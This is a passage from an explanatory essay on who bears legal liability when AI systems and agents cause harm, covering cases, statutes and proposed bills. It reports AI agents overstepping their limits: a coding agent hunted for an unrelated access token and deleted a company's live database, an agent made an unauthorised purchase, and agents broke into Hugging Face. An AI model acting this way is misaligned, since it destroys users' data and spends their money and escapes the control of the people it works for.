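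The victims benefited from being bystanders. If McGee had been the injured person and had sued Tesla, the same split of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. The jury didn't give reasons, so nobody knows how much weight it put on the roads where Autopilot could be used and how much on driver monitoring. Tesla had to pay, but the jurors didn't have to identify who at the company had decided to leave the road restriction out of the software, and that person didn't have to explain the choice.

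In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

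The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, makes the main business argument for Tesla. Florida courts judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was made. The groups argue that geofencing, camera monitoring of drivers and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, and that no consumer expected them. They warn that jurors judge old designs with hindsight. They also see a perverse incentive, since a company that offers no driver assistance can't be sued for failing to restrict it.

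These arguments are stronger against the braking claim than against the geofencing claim. More sensitive brakes can stop a car for hazards that don't exist, which was Uber's worry in Tempe. But Tesla had already decided which roads suited Autosteer and said so in its manual. A competitor's system enforced a similar limit, so the technology existed even if it wasn't yet customary. The incentive problem is real, but a company can avoid liability for a dangerous entry by leaving it off the list, and sometimes it should.

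The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. The business groups calculate the cap from Tesla's share of those damages, which gives $127.71 million. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the award intact. If the appeals court upholds the verdict but accepts the lower cap, the total will fall to about $170 million. In 2025 a Florida appeals court also rejected a claim for punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it.

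### Is AI software a product?

A car or a delivery robot is a product, and its software is part of it. A software agent that customers use through a website is harder to classify. Haykel reports that US courts have typically treated software sold by itself as a service rather than a product. The victim must then usually prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care.

US courts have long distinguished things that people use from ideas that people read. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product and rejected their claim against the publisher. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might count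 as a product.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), by contrast, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law. It wasn't sold commercially, and it supplied information and recommendations, not a physical object. New Jersey judges used the algorithm to estimate whether a defendant was safe to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind it when a defendant was accused of killing her son three days after being released.

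*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is an important early ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its conversations. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content.

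These complaints were about missing restrictions, so Conway's reasoning could extend to a list of permitted actions. If an agent deletes someone's files, the victim can object to the entry that allowed deletion without objecting to anything the agent wrote. But Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the defects and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may follow *Rodgers* instead, especially where an agent gives advice and a person acts on it.

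Even if software is a product, the kind of defect still matters. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims because they wouldn't have to propose an alternative design. A robot that fails to detect motorcycles because its camera software was trained on too few examples of them might then be defective without any debate about costs. The 50-metre limit would still be a design question, because the manufacturer chose it deliberately.

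### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or provides it online. It excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures someone in 2030, unless an update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

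A victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the factors a court must consider apply directly to permitted-action lists:

- how the manufacturer designed, described and explained the product
- how people could reasonably be expected to use it, which can include foreseeable misuse
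- whether it can keep learning or acquire new features after release
- how other products that people connect to it could affect it
- which safety requirements apply, including cybersecurity requirements
- whether a company or regulator has recalled it

If drivers routinely use a steering system on roads that the manual rules out, the manufacturer can't rely on the manual alone. The robot's manufacturer would face a similar argument if it knew that drivers ignored the 30 km/h limit that the 50-metre rule is based on.

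#### Getting and using the evidence

A victim who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. In the robot's case, the order could cover the version history of the list, the camera tests and the reasons for choosing 50 metres. A company may still break disclosure rules. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain crash data, which an outside researcher later retrieved.

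The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. It must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. It must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect.

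The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A motorcyclist who can't explain why the robot's planner chose a crossing could use this rule. The company can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence.

The presumption about broken safety rules will be less useful at first, because a victim can't cite a breach of the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules until those rules apply.

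#### Updates and defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect came from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the robot's manufacturer raises the limit on crossing speeds after release, it is liable for a defect in the new list. If it learns that motorcycles keep coming close to the robots and leaves the 50-metre limit unchanged, it can't use the release date as a defence. But a later, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Otherwise manufacturers would have a reason not to improve their lists.

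Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. If a law required robots to cross whenever no vehicle was within 50 metres, the manufacturer wouldn't be liable for obeying it. Like the government contractor defence in the United States, this protects a company from paying for a choice that public officials made. The defence doesn't cover compliance with voluntary standards, so a developer that follows a harmonised standard can still lose a lawsuit brought by an injured person.

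Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance of that knowledge. The defence wouldn't excuse a limit set without accounting for speeding motorcycles, but it might cover an unknown weakness in a new kind of AI model. Member states may restrict or remove this defence under certain conditions, so a victim's chances can still depend on the country.

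#### National law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new product liability act in December 2025. A victim can't sue a private company under the directive alone. In a country that misses the deadline, judges would have to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

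The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs most fault-based claims.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. The two are closer for design defects in the United States, where courts applying the risk-utility test judge whether the design was reasonable. The victim doesn't have to show that any particular person was careless, but the court still weighs costs against risks much as it would in a negligence case. People who propose strict liability for AI often mean something stronger, in which the company pays for harm its system causes even if no better design was available.

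The economist Steven Shavell gave a classic argument for strict liability in 1980. Both negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take reasonable care, but only strict liability makes it consider how much of a dangerous activity to do. Suppose the robot fleet has the tighter crossing conditions and makes a profit of $25,000 a year before paying for any injuries, but still causes injuries with an expected cost of $32,000 a year. Under negligence, the careful manufacturer pays nothing for them and keeps the fleet running. Under strict liability, it would lose $7,000 a year, so it would stop or find a safer method.

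Under strict liability, the victim also does not have to argue about what reasonable care means for a technology with few established practices. This matters for lists because the record of who chose a limit may be missing or held by the manufacturer.

The same figures can support the other side. Suppose the robots replace vans that would have caused $30,000 a year in injuries, with nobody at fault and so no compensation owed under negligence. The robots then add only $2,000 a year in injuries and produce $25,000 in profit, so society is better off with them. Strict liability for the robots alone would still lead the company to withdraw them, because it would owe $32,000 a year. Herbosch calls this benefit externalisation: the company bears the costs of its AI while other people receive much of the benefit. He argues that AI needs only targeted changes to existing tort law, because courts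 have handled similar difficulties. For example, they already deal with uncertain causation when a patient who received bad treatment might not have recovered even with good treatment.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, suggest comparing a self-driving car with a careful human driver. This gives courts a familiar standard, and Cruise's car would have failed it, since an attentive driver would have stopped after hitting someone. But a car that is safer than people on average can still fail in ways that no person would, and some systems, such as a knee-high robot that can't exceed 6 km/h, have no human equivalent.

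Haykel describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. A government could give companies immunity in return for safety measures such as outside audits and public disclosures, or it could pay victims from a no-fault fund. Immunity would remove much of the financial pressure to write a careful list, so the audits would have to be good enough to replace it. A fund would compensate the motorcyclist quickly, but it would do little to discourage companies from setting bad limits unless their contributions rose with the harm they caused.

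The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is a stranger who gains nothing from the system and can do little to avoid it, like the pedestrians in the robot's district. It is weaker when the victim is a user who understood the risks and turned on a dangerous permission anyway.

### Losses that product liability doesn't cover

Product liability law developed around personal injury and property damage, but software agents often cause other kinds of loss. In February 2025 a Washington Post reporter logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his grocery account, and it spent $31.43 of his money on eggs without his permission. No one was hurt and nothing was damaged, so his loss was purely economic. US product liability generally doesn't cover such losses, whatever the amount, and it usually doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself either.

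The EU directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. If an agent with permission to delete files wipes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim under the directive, but a company whose customer database it wipes does not. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves.

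Other laws may help. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, finding that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Data protection and discrimination laws cover some other harms. A business customer usually has to rely on its contract, which may cap the supplier's liability. For an agent that can spend money or delete business records, that cap may affect the supplier's incentives more than product liability law does.

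## How is liability divided when several parties wrote parts of the list?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Four companies had helped determine what the agent could do, and each could point to a mistake by another. The law has long had rules for dividing a loss among several companies, but courts have rarely had to apply them to software agents.

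### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system, it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.

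Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also delete stored data. The agent sent one command, and within nine seconds the live database was gone and its backups appeared to be gone too. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

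Railway later recovered everything, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), so the lasting loss was probably some days of disruption and extra work.

| Company | What it decided | What it could have done to prevent the deletion | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | How to train the model that proposed the command | Train the model to ask before deleting anything | Crane's account quotes no response |
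| Cursor (tool maker) | Which tools the agent had and what its built-in instructions were | Block such commands or ask the user first | Its documentation had advertised guardrails against destructive commands |
| Railway (cloud provider) | What each token allowed and how quickly a deletion took effect | Delay deletions or require confirmation | The token had more access than the work required, and deletions now take 48 hours |
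| PocketOS (customer) | Which files the agent could read and where to keep backups | Keep the token out of those files and store a recent backup elsewhere | Railway had not warned it what the token could do |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane writes that they can't at all, while Abdelwahab describes three kinds of token, covering a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says that PocketOS's was the broadest. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have helped. A token that manages the live system's web addresses has to reach the live project, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of the three kinds as limited to particular actions.

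Railway's own rules were also inconsistent in how they limited deletion. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same command, as the agent did, the volume was deleted immediately.

Cursor's protection consisted partly of written instructions, which reportedly told the agent never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule didn't cover deleting a database, and an instruction can't stop a model from breaking it. The agent quoted the rule in a "confession" it wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, but Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published ones.

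Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames PocketOS for giving the agent access to its live system. Crane would presumably reply that the agent was supposed to be working on the test copy. But anyone who lets an agent read a file containing a token also lets it do whatever the token allows.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reads Railway's post as admitting some fault. A court might not be able to treat Railway's repair as evidence of fault, because US evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence. Without such rules, companies might hesitate to fix things.

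### Makers of sound components

US law protects a company that supplies a sound part for someone else's badly designed product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US case law, sets out the usual rule. The supplier is liable only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective.

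A 1996 case about jaw implants shows how strongly the law can protect suppliers of raw materials. Vitek made the implants, each with a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon, and many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon is safe in many uses and Vitek had designed the implant. The court didn't want to make suppliers investigate every product their customers might build.

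The developer of a general-purpose AI model would argue that it should be treated as DuPont was, because its model can write code safely for millions of people and the tool maker decides which commands the model can run. But a victim could answer that a model that looks for credentials nobody gave it is itself defective. The developer would also lose the protection if its engineers had helped the tool maker design the agent's permissions and that design was defective. The maker of the delivery robot's camera is in a safer position. If the camera detects motorcycles as well as its maker promised, the maker isn't liable for the 50-metre limit.

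The rule suits products whose parts somebody chose in advance. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that an agent can now pass work to other agents while it runs, including agents from different companies. If the combination does harm, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts no person selected. A developer that lets its agent pass work to any other agent has written a very broad entry in the list of permitted actions, which would be a reason to hold it responsible for the combination.

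### Firms that follow a customer's plans

Under another defence, a manufacturer isn't negligent for following its customer's plans unless they are so obviously dangerous that a competent manufacturer would have refused. This defence resembles the protection for government contractors in *Boyle*, but it is older and also covers private customers.

Suppose a supermarket orders delivery robots and specifies the 50-metre limit in writing. The manufacturer might reasonably assume that the supermarket had studied the local traffic. It couldn't reasonably assume the same about a 5-metre limit, because a car doing 30 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.6 seconds.

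States disagree about whether the defence also works against a strict liability claim. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color and Chemical* (1982), a company rebuilt part of an industrial press to the press owner's plans, without a safety guard, and the press crushed a worker's hand. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the company could be strictly liable even though it had followed the plans. An AI developer that switches off a confirmation step at a customer's request would therefore be legally safer if it warned the customer in writing.

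### What each defendant pays

Most US states let a jury divide fault by percentage among everyone involved, including the victim. They reduce the victim's compensation by their share of the fault, and many deny any compensation to a victim who was mostly to blame. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, still generally deny compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

States differ more over what happens when one defendant can't pay. Suppose a robot injures a blameless motorcyclist, and a jury awards $1 million for medical costs and lost wages and another $1 million for pain and suffering. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the manufacturer, for the 50-metre limit, and 40% on the delivery company, for allowing the robot onto a fast road. The delivery company is bankrupt.

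| Rule | Manufacturer pays | Motorcyclist goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share, as in Florida | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Each can owe all the financial losses but only its share of the rest, as in California | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| Each can owe everything | $2 million | Nothing |

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. The liability rule therefore decides whether the victim or the other defendant bears the loss when a small company can't pay. This is likely to matter for AI because a large developer's model often reaches the public through much smaller firms.

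For product claims, however, a California appeals court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997) that each company in the supply chain of a single defective product is strictly liable for the victim's full losses, including pain and suffering. The motorcyclist would therefore do better to show that the robot was defective than that each company was careless.

### Contracts between the companies

PocketOS suffered a purely economic loss, which product liability generally doesn't cover, so its contracts with Railway and Cursor would probably matter more than any of these rules. If a similar company lost $200,000 and a court found it and its cloud provider equally at fault, the provider would owe $100,000. But if the company paid $1,000 a month and the contract capped the provider's liability at a year's fees, the company would receive $12,000.

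Companies can also agree that one will cover claims against the other, which lawyers call an indemnity. The delivery company might promise to reimburse the robot's manufacturer for any injury claims. The motorcyclist, who signed nothing, could still sue either of them. The car rental firms did have a contract with PocketOS, which had sold them software, so they could make a claim under it, but they probably had no agreement with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

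The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026) claims that leading AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws and is promoting its own bill, but the claim is plausible because a start-up has little bargaining power with its main supplier. However, California law doesn't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for deliberate harm, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that only cap damages. The rule wouldn't cover an ordinary careless mistake in a token system.

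### The EU's rules on several companies

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim through a contract, or by proving that a third party also contributed to the damage. A court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was at fault.

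If a component is defective, its maker and the manufacturer of the whole product are both liable. "Component" includes software and some connected digital services, so it could cover a cloud-based model that steers the robot. The component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence covers roughly the same cases as the two American ones combined. The camera maker could use it against a claim about the 50-metre limit, but not against a claim that its camera missed a motorcycle it should have detected.

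After paying the victim, a company can generally recover money from the others responsible. A small software firm can protect itself by having the manufacturer agree in advance not to recover money from it. Such an agreement moves the loss from the smaller company to the larger one, which is unusual for a contract.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer too. If the delivery company bypassed the enforcement layer and doubled the robot's top speed, it would probably be liable for the result as if it had built the robot. It would have a defence if the accident came from a part it hadn't changed.

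#### Deployers who become providers

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. But a deployer or another company takes them on if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk
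- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

For example, an employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would become the provider of that system, because hiring is a high-risk use. The employer would then have to manage the system's risks, document it and arrange human oversight. The original provider would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

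A deployer doesn't become a provider by using settings that the provider planned for. A modification is "substantial" only if the provider didn't foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If a provider lets deployers choose any speed up to 6 km/h, a deployer who picks 5 km/h hasn't made a substantial modification. The provider therefore has some control over where its own duties end. A provider that rules out many uses on paper but leaves them easy to switch on could pass its duties to customers who don't realise they have accepted them.

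These duties are owed to regulators and don't determine who compensates whom. The provider's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might also try to blame the AI itself. In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and the tribunal rejected the argument. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as AB 316, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

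Before the law passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument. Two business groups opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The final law expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three.

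In a Californian case like PocketOS's, Cursor couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to delete the database. It could still argue, with much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen the agent searching unrelated files for a token. That defence should weaken over time, as each published incident makes the next easier to foresee.

The law neither makes the claimant's case easier to prove nor divides the loss. Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS had all developed or used the AI, so none of them could blame it, but each could still blame the other two. The ban on blaming the AI may not cover Railway, because it had only received the agent's command. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a record each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it and what instructions it was following. Without such a record, a court may have no way to tell which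 of Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS was at fault.

### The federal position and its limits

The Trump administration also wants to hold companies responsible for what their agents do, but under existing law. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objected to describing AI agents as if they were people. Ferguson thinks companies use this language to avoid liability for results they caused, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

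The comparison works best when a company directs its own agent. Nobody told Cursor's agent to delete PocketOS's database, and Ferguson's remark leaves open whether the tool was Anthropic's, Cursor's or PocketOS's. He had earlier opposed an FTC order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because he didn't think a developer should be penalised merely for what customers might do with a general-purpose product. The FTC has since cancelled that order.

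His remarks, made at a conference, are also not a rule. The law he enforces covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Private victims can't sue under that law, but the FTC can demand documents and has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits they enforced.

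Hacking law may not cover AI agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and a company whose agent breaks in by itself may not have intended the break-in. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

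### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI reportedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

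OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the problem was so widely known, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

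The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering activities that endanger the community. It is asking a judge to order changes, impose penalties and take away any profits from the risky practices. Four advocacy groups had made a related claim four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Neither case involves a company seeking compensation for an agent's attack on its systems.

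Bonta's case could produce an important ruling on what a developer should foresee. It will be less useful for deciding how to divide liability among several parties, because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and set the agents' limits itself.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The main argument for holding developers liable is their control over the system. An article in Lawfare argues that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards. They can also spread the cost of safety across their customers through prices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding a product's creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. Developers also hold most of the evidence and are more likely to be able to pay.

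The deployer, though, knows where the system will work and what it can reach. Anthropic could not have known that one of PocketOS's files contained a powerful token. If developers always paid for the damage, their customers would have less reason to look for such tokens, and developers might remove useful permissions from careful customers to protect themselves from careless ones. The deployer also decides how much to use the system and profits from using it.

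How liability is divided depends heavily on what the developer disclosed. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects victims to argue that suppliers failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks, and expects courts to ask whether deployers took care in choosing a supplier. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

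Economists often recommend putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the PocketOS case, that was probably Railway, rather than the model's developer or deployer. Railway's 48-hour delay protects all its customers from both human and AI mistakes. Having thousands of customers search their own files for old tokens would be slow, and they would miss some. A rule that always held the developer liable, or always the deployer, would have left Railway with little reason to add the delay.

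For an injured stranger, the EU's approach seems better than either fixed rule. The motorcyclist can claim full compensation from any liable company, and the companies, which have the records, can then argue about who wrote which entry. Business customers that chose some of the settings themselves have a weaker case for this treatment, and dividing their losses by fault gives both sides a reason to be careful.

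Members of Congress have proposed several different answers:

| Proposal | Who would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers for defective AI systems, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse them |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers, which would both have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy (2026) | Developers that don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities |
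| Draft from Representative Lori Trahan (2026) | Developers, even if they took reasonable care |

Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describe the AI LEAD Act and the Trump America AI Act, and Stanciuc describes the other two. The AI LEAD Act also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could restrict the contract terms that worry the Future of Life Institute. The bill would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That would spare small firms the cost of a trial over a model they can't inspect, but it could be too generous to a deployer that caused the harm by adding a dangerous permission.

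## Should a named person answer for the list?

The bills before Congress would make companies pay for harm, but a company can pay without anyone explaining why a dangerous action was on the list. The Tesla jury, for example, never had to find out who left the road restriction out of the software. A few regulators deal with this by requiring a named person to approve an automated system's limits, or to vouch for what the company reports about them.

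### People who approve trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is software that decides what to buy or sell and when, usually within limits on price, order size and total exposure. Since 2018 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required a certificate for the job of approving one. The job includes approving an algorithm's release, a change to any part of it, or a combination of algorithms, and deciding whether an algorithm complies with the rules of the regulator and the exchange. Under the FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, a firm should let only certified employees do this work. The firm issues the certificates itself, after checking each year that the person is fit for the job.

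The FCA also defines who counts as having approved something. When several people sign off different aspects, all of them count as approvers. When several sign off the same aspect, only the most senior counts, unless the firm lets that person sign without reviewing the junior's decision in detail. In that case both count, so neither can shift the blame to the other. A firm needs a certified approver even for an algorithm it bought, or for a familiar one it starts using on a new exchange.

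If these rules covered the delivery robot, at least two people would approve the 50-metre limit, one at the manufacturer and one at the delivery company. The delivery company might also need a new approval before sending the robot to another district.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also expects them to treat any variation of an algorithm as a new one. According to the PRA's *Testing and deployment*, people who did not write the code should test it. Under another UK rule, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, someone designated by senior management must authorise every release and substantial update.

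The regulators can fine a certified employee who fails to act with due skill, care and diligence, and can ban that person from the industry. FCA rules forbid the firm from paying the fine or insuring against it, which makes it harder to hire someone simply to take the blame.

Few public cases involve regulators using these powers against someone who approved an algorithm. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. No limit rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss the warnings without reading them all. The regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024 and announced no penalty against any individual.

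In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined a senior manager over a technology failure. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose customers lost access to their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in 2018. The regulator fined him £81,620 because he hadn't properly checked that the bank's main supplier was ready. The fine was for poor checking rather than the breakdown itself, so a manager who had checked carefully could have defended himself.

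In April, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that ministers would remove the certificates from statute. Most of the 58 consultation responses that addressed the question supported this. Large firms described thousands of yearly assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority said it supports accountability below the most senior managers. Parliament must change the law before the regulators can write their own replacement. Many respondents wanted it to focus on jobs with real potential for harm, which could easily include approving a trading algorithm.

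### A chief executive's yearly certificate

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct market access to have automatic controls that reject an order if it exceeds a set credit or capital limit or seems to be a mistake. These controls serve the same purpose as the robot's enforcement layer. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the chief executive a personal duty to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

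The rule attaches no special penalty to the certificate. The SEC uses its ordinary powers against firms, and could use them against an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes regular testing as the basis for the certificate. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it, so the US rules cover them as well as the executive at the top.

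The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. In July 2012 a technician at Knight forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August the old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The company paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, and the SEC charged no individual. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's certificate because it stated that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied.

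The rule is still in force. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on it. But a yearly signature is a crude check on software that can change every day. A chief executive can't inspect each setting and has to rely on assurances from staff, so the certificate helps only if it makes the executive demand better assurances.

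### Safety information about self-driving vehicles

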